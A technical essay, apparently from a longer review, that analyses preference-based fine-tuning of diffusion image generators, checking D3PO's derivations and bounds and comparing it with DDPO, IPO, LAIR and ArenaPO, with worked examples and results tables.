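$$L_t = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l, c)}\right)$$

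This is the DPO loss with the probability of a single denoising step in place of the probability of a finished output. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution, so each logarithm needs only two squared distances:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)} = \frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The loss falls when the tuned generator's prediction moves towards the next picture on the winner's path, or away from the next picture on the loser's. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the logarithm is 2 for the winner and −2 for the loser, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51, down from 0.69 when both logarithms are 0.

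One comparison of finished images therefore supplies 20 training examples. Yang and colleagues justify this by assuming that every step on the winning image's path was better than the corresponding step on the other path. They borrow the idea from game-playing programs, which often give every move in a won game a reward of 1 and every move in a lost game −1. Taken literally, the assumption is false, since a player can make a bad move and still win. It works in games because, over the many games a program plays, good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses. D3PO relies on the same averaging.

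### Why direct DPO needs so much memory

DPO needs the probability of a whole output. For a language model, that output is the finished text. For an image generator, Yang and colleagues take it to be the whole path from noise to image, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its 20 to 50 steps. The obvious way to compute how a change in the weights would affect that product is to keep the network's internal calculations for every step in memory at once. Yang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 6 GB per half-finished picture and more than 100 GB in total, even with LoRA, which freezes the generator's original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Their graphics processors had 32 GB each. D3PO computes the loss for one step at a time, so it never has to hold the whole path in memory.

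The 100 GB figure describes the straightforward way to program DPO, though, and there is a way round it that leaves the loss alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient of the whole-path loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{path}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c) - \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)\big]$$

where $m$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, added up over all the steps. A program can first compute $m$ without storing anything for the gradients, then go through the steps one by one and add up their contributions. The price is an extra pass through the network. Black and colleagues already add up gradients over the denoising steps in their own method. Memory is therefore a good reason to avoid the obvious program, but it doesn't by itself require a new loss. The new loss also changes the training,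 because D3PO computes a separate factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ for each step where whole-path DPO uses one factor for all of them.

Using the probability of the finished image instead of the saved path creates a different problem. Gradients traced back through the entire sampling process can vanish or explode, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025).

### Does the normalising factor cancel?

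Yang and colleagues claim more for D3PO than a saving in memory. They argue that updating the generator in this way is equivalent to learning the best possible reward model first and then tuning on it. Their argument applies the reasoning behind DPO to single steps. Let $Q(x_t, x_{t-1})$ be the action value, which is the score the finished image can be expected to reach if the generator moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ now and continues as well as possible afterwards. (The prompt is the same throughout, so these formulas omit it.) The generator should favour steps with a high $Q$, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps each step close to the reference model. Their Proposition 1 gives the solution as

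$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\; e^{Q(x_t,x_{t-1})/\beta}$$

Solving for $Q$ gives $Q = \beta \log(p^*/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Putting the difference between two such values into the Bradley–Terry formula produces the D3PO loss.

The proposition is wrong as printed, because the right-hand side generally doesn't add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next steps a probability of 0.5 each, their action values are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula gives 1.36 and 0.5, which add up to 1.86. Dividing by this total, the normalising factor $Z(x_t)$, gives the correct probabilities, 73% and 27%. The proof omits this factor because it treats the right-hand side as a probability distribution that the generator could match exactly.

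In ordinary DPO the omission would be harmless, because both outputs answer the same prompt and share the same factor. Here the factor depends on the half-finished picture. The two paths start from the same noise, so it cancels at the first step. From the second step onwards the pictures differ, and the correct difference in action value is

$$Q^w - Q^l = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w)} - \beta \log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l)} + \beta\log\frac{Z(x_t^w)}{Z(x_t^l)}$$

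D3PO leaves out the last term. The quantity $\beta \log Z(x_t)$ measures how promising a half-finished picture already is, so without it the loss attributes to the current step an advantage that earlier steps created. Suppose the winning fox was already well composed after five steps and the losing one was not, and step 15 was equally ordinary on both paths. The ideal generator would leave step 15 unchanged, but D3PO makes it more likely on the winner's path and less likely on the loser's.

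Later methods compare only steps that start from the same picture. In *TMPO* (2026), several paths branch off from one half-finished picture, so the normalising factor is the same for all of them and cancels in their relative probabilities. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TailorPO, which makes two versions of the next picture from the same $x_t$. It ranks them by predicting the clean image each would lead to and scoring the predictions. The next step starts from the better version.

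Ren and colleagues also make two objections to D3PO. One is that the order of the finished images is a poor guide to the order of the half-finished ones. The value of a half-finished image is the average score over every way of completing it, but D3PO uses only one completion. They show pairs whose ranking by aesthetic score or ImageReward reverses between the half-finished and finished images. This objection seems right, and it is similar to the problem with the normalising factor.

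Their other objection concerns the direction of the update. When the network responds to changes in its weights in about the same way on both paths, the update is proportional to

$$(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l) + \big(\mu_\theta(x_t^l) - \mu_\theta(x_t^w)\big)$$

and Ren and colleagues argue that the second bracket pulls the generator towards the losing image. That reading is hard to accept. Each new picture is the prediction plus random noise, $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t) + \sigma_t\epsilon$, as long as the generator is still close to the version that made the images. Substituting this leaves only $\sigma_t(\epsilon^w - \epsilon^l)$. The second bracket cancels a difference between the two predictions that is already inside the first, and the update points towards the noise that the winner happened to draw. The trouble is that one draw of noise out of 20 has little influence on which image wins,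 so each label says little about any single step.

### How tight is Proposition 2?

The derivation has another gap. As Yang and colleagues set it up, the Bradley–Terry formula links a person's choice to the scores that the two paths actually earned, while $Q$ is only the score they could be expected to earn. Proposition 2 is meant to show that replacing one with the other barely changes the predicted probability of a choice. Let $v$ be the variance of the final score around $Q$, let $\Delta$ be the distance between the highest and lowest possible values of $Q$, and let $\delta$ be the allowed probability that the bound fails. According to the proposition, the two probabilities then differ by less than

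$$\frac{(e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta})(e^{v}-1)}{16\,\delta}$$

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. If the action values span 5 units and the failure probability is 5%, the bound is about $185\,(e^v-1)$. This falls below 1 only if the variance is under about 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 0.07. With a variance of 1, the bound is about 319. Even if the action values span only 1 unit, the variance has to stay below 0.23.

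Yang and colleagues note that the bound approaches zero as the variance does. But they state the proposition for the first denoising step, where the variance is likely to be largest because almost all of the random noise is still to come. If final scores hardly varied from that point on, the two images would usually score nearly the same, and comparing them would do little to train the generator.

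The proof also contains two mistakes. First, it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. Suppose two action values are 2 apart and the final scores vary independently around them, each with a variance of 1. The Bradley–Terry probability is 88% when computed from the action values, but its average over the actual scores is about 82%. Second, the proof misapplies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. It divides the variance by the distance from the mean instead of the distance squared. Correcting this replaces the bound with its square root. The corrected bound reaches 1 at the same variance but is weaker at smaller variances. At a variance of 0.001, it is 0.43 instead of 0.19.

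### Why it can work anyway

The claimed equivalence with an optimal reward model therefore remains unproven. A simpler argument, which needs neither proposition, explains why D3PO should still raise a score. Before the first update, the tuned generator is identical to the reference model, so $\sigma$ equals 0.5 at every step. Adding up the steps, a pair then moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c) - \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)\big]$$

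Apart from the constant in front, this is the reinforcement learning formula that Black and colleagues use, with a score of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

The missing normalising factor does less harm in this setting. If a half-finished picture is so good that almost any continuation wins, D3PO raises the probability of every continuation the generator tries. These probabilities must add up to one, so raising them all equally has no net effect. Over many pairs, training therefore favours the steps that win more often than the alternatives from the same picture. The misplaced credit mostly adds noise, which more pairs reduce. As training moves the generator away from the reference model, the factors begin to differ between steps, and the match with reinforcement learning is only approximate. Experiments are needed to show whether D3PO then keeps up with methods that use the actual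 scores.

### The experiments with computed objectives

Yang and colleagues tested D3PO on three objectives: compressibility (small JPEG files), incompressibility (large JPEG files) and aesthetic quality (the score from the LAION predictor). They optimised each one alone. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each prompt named one of 45 common animals. Training took 400 rounds of 80 images, or 32,000 in all, and they repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

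They compared D3PO with three methods that received the numeric scores. One was denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a reinforcement learning method from Black and colleagues. Its simplest version updates the generator once per batch of images. A slightly more effective version reuses each batch for several updates. It multiplies each denoising step's contribution by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and limits the update when that ratio differs from 1 by more than 0.0001.

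For each prompt, DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and it normalizes each new score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose small files are the goal and the fox images so far average 100 kilobytes with a standard deviation of 20. An 80-kilobyte image then counts as +1 and a 40-kilobyte image as +3. DDPO therefore scores an image relative to others for the same prompt, much as D3PO does. But DDPO also uses how much better an image scores, while D3PO would record the same win over an average image in both cases. The experiment tests whether this extra information matters, which is a narrower contrast than using scores versus not using them.

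The next baseline, Fan and colleagues' DPOK, adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Black and colleagues compared it with DDPO on four prompts, using ImageReward as the objective, and DDPO scored higher without a penalty. They took the DPOK figures from Fan and colleagues' paper instead of running DPOK themselves.

The last baseline is reward-weighted training, which keeps the ordinary diffusion loss but gives high-scoring images more weight. Fan and colleagues describe it as training on a fixed set of images made by the original generator, so the generator can only learn to imitate the best images in that set. Black and colleagues tested versions that also made new images between rounds, but DDPO still beat them on all three objectives.

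Yang and colleagues present the results as learning curves, with no table of final scores. They report being surprised that D3PO was "nearly on par" with the methods that used the scores directly. In their sample images, training for small files simplified the backgrounds and removed detail, and training for large files added texture.

Ren and colleagues later ran DDPO and D3PO and did publish final scores. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and animal prompts, but trained on 10,000 images. Each row of the table shows generators tuned and graded on the same objective.

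| Objective | Untuned | DDPO (numeric scores) | D3PO (order only) | TailorPO (order only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.79 | 6.57 | 6.46 | 6.66 |
| ImageReward | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| HPSv2 | 27.51 | 28.00 | 27.80 | 28.37 |
| PickScore | 20.20 | 20.24 | 20.40 | 20.34 |
| File size, as a negative number | −105.5 | −37.4 | −29.3 | −6.7 |

D3PO achieved 86% of DDPO's improvement on the aesthetic score, 88% on ImageReward and 59% on HPSv2. It improved more than DDPO on PickScore and file size. Ren and colleagues also tested the tuned generators on 500 more complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic that weren't used in training. D3PO did better than DDPO on every measure except HPSv2, with an aesthetic score of 6.14 against 5.94, so training only on which image scored higher doesn't seem to make the generator worse at handling new prompts.

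A low learning rate may have hurt DDPO's results. Ren and colleagues took their training settings from Yang and colleagues, who trained D3PO with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00003. Black and colleagues found that DDPO with LoRA needed a higher rate than usual, and used 0.0003. If Ren and colleagues ran DDPO at the lower rate, their DDPO results understate how well training on numeric scores can work.

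TailorPO also trains on order alone, and it beat DDPO on all five objectives. This supports the idea that order is enough, but some of TailorPO's lead may come from extra feedback. It compares two candidates at each of five denoising steps, whereas D3PO compares two images once at the end.

### The experiments with human choices

Yang and colleagues also used D3PO on problems for which they had no scorer. People labelled all the training images in these experiments, so the results are evidence that D3PO can learn from human choices. The experiments did not test whether a computed score can replace those choices.

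In the experiments on hands, bodies and safety, the generator made seven images per prompt from the same starting noise, and people marked the bad ones. In the experiment on bodies, every unmarked image counted as better than every marked one, with no ranking inside either group. Marking three of the seven images can give up to 12 pairs this way, and is much quicker than making 12 separate choices. The newly tuned generator from each round became the reference model for the next, so the loss limited how far the generator could move in a single round but did not keep it close to the original.

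All the hand images came from the prompt "1 hand". The share of normal hands rose markedly over the five rounds of training, though some deformities remained. Yang and colleagues observe that the tuned generator mostly drew an open hand with the fingers spread, so it may have learned to stick to an easy pose more than it learned anatomy.

For whole bodies they switched to Anything v5, a generator known for anime characters, which sometimes drew extra limbs or badly proportioned heads. They collected 483 illustrations from anime games, kept the 442 that showed characters, and used an automatic tagger to turn each into a prompt. The rate of deformities fell significantly at first and then levelled off.

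The safety experiment used 14 suggestive prompts, including "ambiguous beauty" and "seductive grace". Yang and colleagues report that the generator consistently produced safe images by the end. They measured this on the images from training, so the result doesn't show how the generator would respond to other risky prompts.

The largest experiment, on prompt match, used 40,000 labelled pairs. The prompts came from ImageReward's published set of 10,000. Five new raters then compared images from four generators on 300 prompts. One generator was untuned, one was trained only on the images people preferred, one used reward-weighted training, and one used D3PO.

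| Generator | Raters' choice | ImageReward | BLIP score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% | 0.27 | 2.06 | 31.9 |
| Reward-weighted | 18.7% | 0.17 | 2.01 | 31.5 |
| Untuned | 14.7% | 0.04 | 1.95 | 30.7 |
| Trained on preferred images | 11.0% | 0.08 | 1.97 | 31.0 |

The raters clearly preferred D3PO, and because they had not labelled the training data, this is good evidence that the method improved prompt match. But people never compared D3PO with DDPO or DPOK, the stronger methods that use numeric scores, on this or any other task.

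The human version of D3PO also needs a lot of feedback. For this reason, *HERO* (2024), which presents a method for learning from fewer human labels, includes D3PO as a baseline only for correcting hands.

### What "comparable to ground-truth rewards" establishes

In Yang and colleagues' published curves, D3PO changed file size and predicted beauty about as much as the methods that used the actual scores. Together with Ren and colleagues' results, this is fairly good evidence that knowing which of two scores is higher is enough to improve an objective. The evidence covers one small generator, mostly simple prompts, and one objective at a time. On HPSv2, using only the order of the scores may give meaningfully worse results.

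None of this shows that people want the objective raised. The experiments with computed objectives used the same score to choose the winners and to grade the results, so a generator could score highly with images that everyone disliked. The clearest example is incompressibility, where the goal is a large file. When Black and colleagues trained a generator for this, it eventually stopped drawing recognisable things and produced noise, which JPEG compresses badly. They had to look at the images and choose the last version from before the decline. Noise would have won every comparison of file sizes, and D3PO would have learned from those comparisons as readily as DDPO did.

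Aesthetic quality is closer to what people want, since its predictor was trained on human ratings, but DDPO raised it partly by turning naturalistic images into artistic drawings, which would not please someone who had asked for a photograph. Raising one score can also lower another. When Ren and colleagues tuned a generator on HPSv2, using a version of TailorPO that also follows the scorer's gradient, the generator's aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.45 and its PickScore from 20.20 to 20.04. Both of those scorers were also trained on human judgements, so the gain on HPSv2 doesn't necessarily mean that people would like the images more.

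The prompt-match experiment is the only one for which Yang and colleagues report both automatic scores and human choices. D3PO came first and reward-weighted training second on all three scores and in the raters' choices. Of the other two generators, the one trained on the preferred images scored slightly higher than the untuned one on all three measures, but the raters chose its images less often, 11.0% of the time against 14.7%. If each prompt counted once, that is 33 prompts against 44, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

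## What a comparison keeps of a score and what it loses

D3PO learns only which of two images scored higher, yet on most objectives it came close to methods that use numeric scores. Learning only from the comparison loses information, but some of that information is better left out.

### Order without units

An increasing transformation is any rule that gives a higher output for a higher input, such as multiplying by 1,000 or taking a logarithm. If $f$ is such a rule, then

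$$s(A) > s(B) \iff f(s(A)) > f(s(B))$$

and every pair keeps its winner. File size can be in bytes, kilobytes or the logarithm of either, and HPSv2 can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The preference pairs come out the same, so the training does too.

DDPO's standardisation gives only part of this protection, because it cancels a change of units but not a switch to a logarithmic scale. If three images take up 50, 100 and 400 kilobytes and the goal is small files, the 100-kilobyte image gets a standardised score of +0.54. Taking logarithms of the sizes first halves that to +0.27. Nobody knows which scale is right for beauty, or whether going from 5 to 6 is worth as much as going from 6 to 7, but a method that uses only the order of the scores doesn't depend on the answer.

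### Near-ties and noisy labels

A comparison discards the size of the gap between two scores, so a pair scored 6.40 and 6.39 has the same effect on training as a pair scored 6.40 and 4.00. Human choices retain more of this information because people disagree. If the scores were Bradley–Terry scores, people would pick the better image about half the time in the first pair and 92% of the time in the second, and with enough choices the percentages would reveal the gaps. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) treat the probability that one output beats another for a given prompt as the basic content of comparison data. A program that compares two fixed scores picks the higher one 100% of the time in both cases. Its comparisons can still preserve an image's rank. Among many images for one prompt, a very good image might beat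 95% of the others and a fairly good one 60%, but a single pair does not reveal these percentages.

Near-ties also produce most of the wrong labels. Suppose a scorer's error on each image is random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The error in the difference between two images then has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2}$, or 0.42, and the chance that the worse image gets the higher score is

$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\text{true gap}}{0.42}\right)$$

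where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true gap of 0.1 this is about 41%, for a gap of 0.5 about 12%, and for a gap of 1.0 about 1%. A method that uses the scores themselves would usually make only a small mistake on the near-tie, since the measured gap is likely to be small too. A method that uses order gives the wrong image the same push as it would give a clear winner. Scoring the pair again doesn't help if the scorer is a fixed network, which returns the same number for the same image every time.

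Near-ties can be dropped, or avoided by pairing the best of many images with the worst. Pukdee and colleagues' analysis supports both methods, since they find that larger margins between outputs make preferences easier to learn from a limited number of comparisons. But a rule such as "drop every pair closer than 0.2" depends on the scorer's units, which don't matter when only the order of the scores is used.

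### Labels that are always certain

Suppose that 80% of people prefer image A to image B, and let $m$ be A's log-ratio in the DPO loss minus B's. Averaged over many people's choices, the loss for the pair is

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(\beta m) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, or $\beta m = 1.39$. Beyond that point, what training gains on the choices for A it more than loses on the choices for B. Disagreement acts as a brake.

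If a scorer always picks A, the loss no longer has the second term, which kept $\beta m$ from growing without limit. The loss is 0.0067 at $\beta m = 5$ and 0.000045 at $\beta m = 10$, and it keeps falling as $\beta m$ grows. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent such labels with finite scores, because it never gives a probability of exactly 1. Pukdee and colleagues state the condition formally. The odds that A beats B must equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each image, which is impossible if B never wins because the odds are then infinite.

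*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if A always beats B, the optimal generator under DPO never makes B, whatever the value of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. The closer the labels come to certainty, the weaker the penalty becomes. Human data have the same problem when each pair has few labels. If 80% of raters prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with one label always looks certain. More labels can help with human data, but not with a computed score, which gives the same label every time.

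According to Azar and colleagues, ordinary RLHF is less affected because in practice its reward model stays well short of the infinite scores needed to fit labels that are certain. DPO has no reward model to limit it, but its training can still stop early, as it does when the number of steps is fixed. D3PO probably has some further protection, because a label that is certain for two finished images is not certain for an early denoising step, after which noise could still have changed the winner.

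Their remedy is IPO, or identity preference optimization. DPO in effect values a winning probability $q$ at $\log(q/(1-q))$, so raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. IPO values the probability at $q$ itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss for a pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

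IPO gives the difference between the two logarithms a target, $1/(2\beta)$, and overshooting it raises the loss. If a reference model makes only two images, A and B, each half the time, and a scorer always prefers A, IPO trains the model to make A 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 51% with $\beta = 10$. DPO pushes that share toward 100% in both cases.

Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three options, where each pair was compared once and one option beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO chose the winning option almost every time at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. The experiment used no images or language models, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how much the problem matters in a real generator.

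IPO stops the model's gap between winner and loser from growing without limit, but it still ignores how far apart their scores were. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is the same constant for every pair, so a pair scored 6.40 and 6.39 gets the same target, $1/(2\beta)$, as a pair scored 6.4 and 4.0. The same paper shows that a fixed target can leave a pair in the wrong order. If the reference model is twice as likely to generate the loser as the winner and $\beta$ is 1, a model that meets the target exactly is still only 0.82 times as likely to generate the winner as the loser.

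### Winning more often and scoring higher on average

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the goal of IPO, which trains a generator on comparisons, as raising the probability of beating a fixed model's output rather than raising a reward. Increasing one can decrease the other.

Suppose a generator can answer a prompt with a plain composition that always scores 5.0, or with an ambitious one that scores 5.2 in 80% of cases and 3.0 in the rest. Suppose too that the low scores are random, so the generator can't learn to avoid them. The ambitious composition wins 80% of comparisons with the plain one, but its average score is only 4.76. Training only on which image scores higher therefore favours the ambitious composition, whereas training on the average score favours the plain one.

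An average score isn't obviously a better guide than a win rate, partly because the average depends on the scale used. If one generator always makes 100-kilobyte files and another makes 50- and 160-kilobyte files equally often, the first has the smaller average, 100 against 105. Averaging the logarithms reverses the result, because the second generator's average then corresponds to about 89 kilobytes. The choice between the two measures should depend on how much a bad picture matters to the user. An occasional failure matters less to someone who generates four images and keeps the best than to someone who prints whatever comes out. CaPO, a method for combining several objectives, replaces raw scores with estimated win rates.

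*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports an average score and a win rate computed from the same scorer. The win rate measures how often one method's image scores higher than the other's, but not by how much. It involves no human judgments, though it is easy to mistake for the result of a user study.

### Training on a group of scores

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, put the size of the gaps back with a method called Diffusion LAIR. It takes all the images available for a prompt, $N$ of them, with scores $r_1$ to $r_N$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to zero:

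$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the top image. With $\tau = 1$, three images scored 6.4, 6.3 and 4.0 get weights of 0.17, 0.12 and −0.29, so training promotes the second-best image about 70% as strongly as the best. A pairwise method that compared those two images would push the second-best down.

Let $d_i$ be the amount by which the tuned generator predicts the noise in image $i$ better than the reference model does, the same quantity that Wallace and colleagues use in place of the probability of a finished picture. LAIR then minimises

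$$-\sum_i w_i d_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i d_i^2$$

so it raises $d_i$ for images with positive weights, while the squared term, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps every $d_i$ moderate. The minimum lies at $d_i = N w_i/(2\lambda)$. Every image has a finite target that depends on its score, so the gap can't run away as it does in DPO.

With two images, the target gap is $\tanh(g/2\tau)/\lambda$, where $g$ is the difference between their scores and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the target gap is $0.005/\lambda$ for images scored 6.40 and 6.39, and $0.83/\lambda$ for images scored 6.4 and 4.0. At $\tau = 0.05$, the value Wang and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the target gaps are $0.10/\lambda$ and $1.00/\lambda$. At a low temperature, all large score differences give nearly the same target gap, so it shows which image scored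 higher but not by how much. The units matter here too, because multiplying every score by 100 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100.

Wang and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic images, up to 30 per prompt, scored with PickScore. They then removed parts of the score information to see what each contributed. One version kept only which image was best. Another kept the full order but replaced the scores with equally spaced values. They also reimplemented RankDPO, an earlier method that learns from the order of a list. The table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,632 test prompts.

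| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| RankDPO, order of the list | 21.64 | 0.40 |
| LAIR, equally spaced ranks | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| LAIR, best image only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| LAIR, full scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Using only the winner of each comparison gave 92% of the improvement in PickScore that full scores gave, and 95% of the improvement in ImageReward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the remaining ImageReward difference of 0.03 corresponds to a 51% chance that people prefer the image from the full-score version. The size of the gaps between scores therefore adds very little here, although all five scorers favoured full scores and Wang and colleagues conclude that it adds something.

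Equally spaced ranks probably did poorly because of the spacing, even though a full ranking contains more information than the winner alone. The spacing treats the difference between the best image and the second as equal to the difference between the 15th and the 16th. If the temperature stayed at 0.05, the best of 30 images would get only about half of the total weight before centring, while the winner-only version would give it almost all. The experiment therefore changes both how concentrated the weights are and how much information about the scores they keep, and it can't cleanly separate the two effects.

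Other settings mattered more than the gaps. On a sample of 100 prompts, cutting the lists from 30 images to two lowered PickScore only from 21.95 to 21.89, but dividing $\lambda$ by five lowered it to 21.32. Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the training scores. Its standard deviation was 1.0, which is large for PickScore, yet the generator kept 69% of its improvement on the full set of test prompts. They didn't train a pairwise method on the same noisy scores, so the size of the gaps may not be why the improvement survived.

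All of these results come from automatic scorers, not human raters, and one of the scorers, PickScore, also supplied the training scores. The best evidence of a wider improvement is on GenEval, which tests whether images show the requested objects and attributes. LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.4 to 51.4, while Diffusion-DPO reached only 43.3. But Diffusion-DPO was trained on users' choices and LAIR on PickScore's scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using scores.

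### Inferring the gap from the generators

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, try to recover the size of a gap when the data contain human choices and no scores at all. Preference datasets usually record which generator made each image. Their method, ArenaPO, treats every choice as a match between two generators and estimates each one's strength as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. It then assumes that each picture's quality is a draw from its generator's distribution, and computes how much better the winner should be, given that it won:

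$$Q = M + S\,\frac{\phi(M/S)}{\Phi(M/S)}, \qquad M = \mu_w - \mu_l, \qquad S = \sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. In their estimates from HPDv3, FLUX.1-dev has a strength of 28.2 and HunyuanDiT, another open generator, has 23.4. When FLUX.1-dev wins, the inferred gap is 4.80. When Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 23.0, beats a generator rated 26.6, the inferred gap is only 0.32, since an upset was probably a narrow win.

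ArenaPO multiplies the gap $Q$ by a small constant and subtracts the result inside the $\sigma$ of the Diffusion-DPO loss. The bigger the gap, the further the generator has to separate the two images to reach the same loss. A pair starts training with a weight of 0.5 if its scaled gap is 0, and 0.88 if it is 2. Li and colleagues describe this as matching the size of the preference, but the loss keeps falling after the generator has passed the margin, so ArenaPO lacks the stopping point that IPO and LAIR have.

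The inferred gap depends only on which generators made the images, so a superb picture and a mediocre one from FLUX.1-dev get the same gap when they beat HunyuanDiT. The formula for $Q$ also leaves out the variation between pictures from the same generator. It uses $s$, which measures uncertainty about a generator's average strength, while the updating procedure has a separate quantity for that variation. If pictures from each generator varied with a standard deviation of 4, say, the gaps of 4.80 and 0.32 would become 6.8 and 3.5, and upsets would count for much more. Some of the strengths look doubtful too, since the HPDv3 estimates put SDXL below Stable Diffusion 1.1, a much older model.

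ArenaPO nevertheless did well in its tests. Li and colleagues kept the Diffusion-DPO settings and also tried giving every pair the same margin, which contains no information about individual gaps. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. K-Sort Eval is an automated evaluation that Li and colleagues say correlates well with human judgement.

| Training | ImageReward | K-Sort Eval |
|---|---|---|
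| None (untuned) | −0.05 | 20.03 |
| Diffusion-DPO, no margin | 0.17 | no figure |
| Same margin of 0.5 for all pairs | 0.37 | 20.72 |
| Same margin of 2.0 for all pairs | 0.64 | 21.16 |
| Same margin of 4.0 for all pairs | 0.57 | 20.95 |
| ArenaPO, inferred margins | 0.69 | 21.63 |

Most of ArenaPO's benefit came from having a margin at all, although Li and colleagues say that a uniform margin brings only limited improvement. The best uniform margin, 3.0, scored 0.65 on ImageReward, achieving 92% of ArenaPO's improvement over Diffusion-DPO. On K-Sort Eval, a uniform margin of 2.0 achieved 71% of ArenaPO's improvement over the untuned generator. Inferred gaps do seem to provide some further benefit. As with LAIR, no people rated the results, and the 79.0% win rate that Li and colleagues report against the untuned generator is an average over five scorers.

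ArenaPO also can't help in the setting D3PO was built for, where both images come from the same generator. $M$ is then always zero, so every pair gets the same gap.

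## Adding several objectives: how scales act as weights

Training on one objective can damage another. When Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, trained a generator only to spell the text in its pictures correctly, its PickScore dropped rapidly. The usual remedy is to train on several objectives at once, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$S(x) = w_1 s_1(x) + w_2 s_2(x) + \dots + w_K s_K(x)$$

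Here $s_k(x)$ is the score of image $x$ on objective $k$, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much one unit of that score counts. The total is a single score, so a program can use it to pick the winner of a preference pair or as a reward. If beauty has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 2, gaining one point of safety makes up for losing two points of beauty.

### The spread of a score is a hidden weight

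Suppose a generator makes three images for one prompt. An aesthetic predictor scores the beauty of each image, and a classifier estimates the probability that it is safe. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Image | Aesthetic score | Safety score | Raw sum | Standardised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 0.95 | 6.15 | −0.33 |
| B | 5.8 | 0.90 | 6.70 | 0.43 |
| C | 6.8 | 0.20 | 7.00 | −0.10 |

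Adding the raw scores selects C, which is almost certainly unsafe. Its lead of 1.0 over B in beauty outweighs its deficit of 0.7 in safety. Expressing the classifier's scores as percentages changes only their units, but the totals become 100.2, 95.8 and 26.8, and A wins.

To see what decides the winner, let $\mathrm{sd}_k$ be the standard deviation of score $k$ over the images under comparison, and let $z_k$ be the standardised score, which is the score minus its mean, divided by $\mathrm{sd}_k$. The difference between an image's total and the average total is then

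$$S(x) - \bar S = \sum_k (w_k\,\mathrm{sd}_k)\, z_k(x)$$

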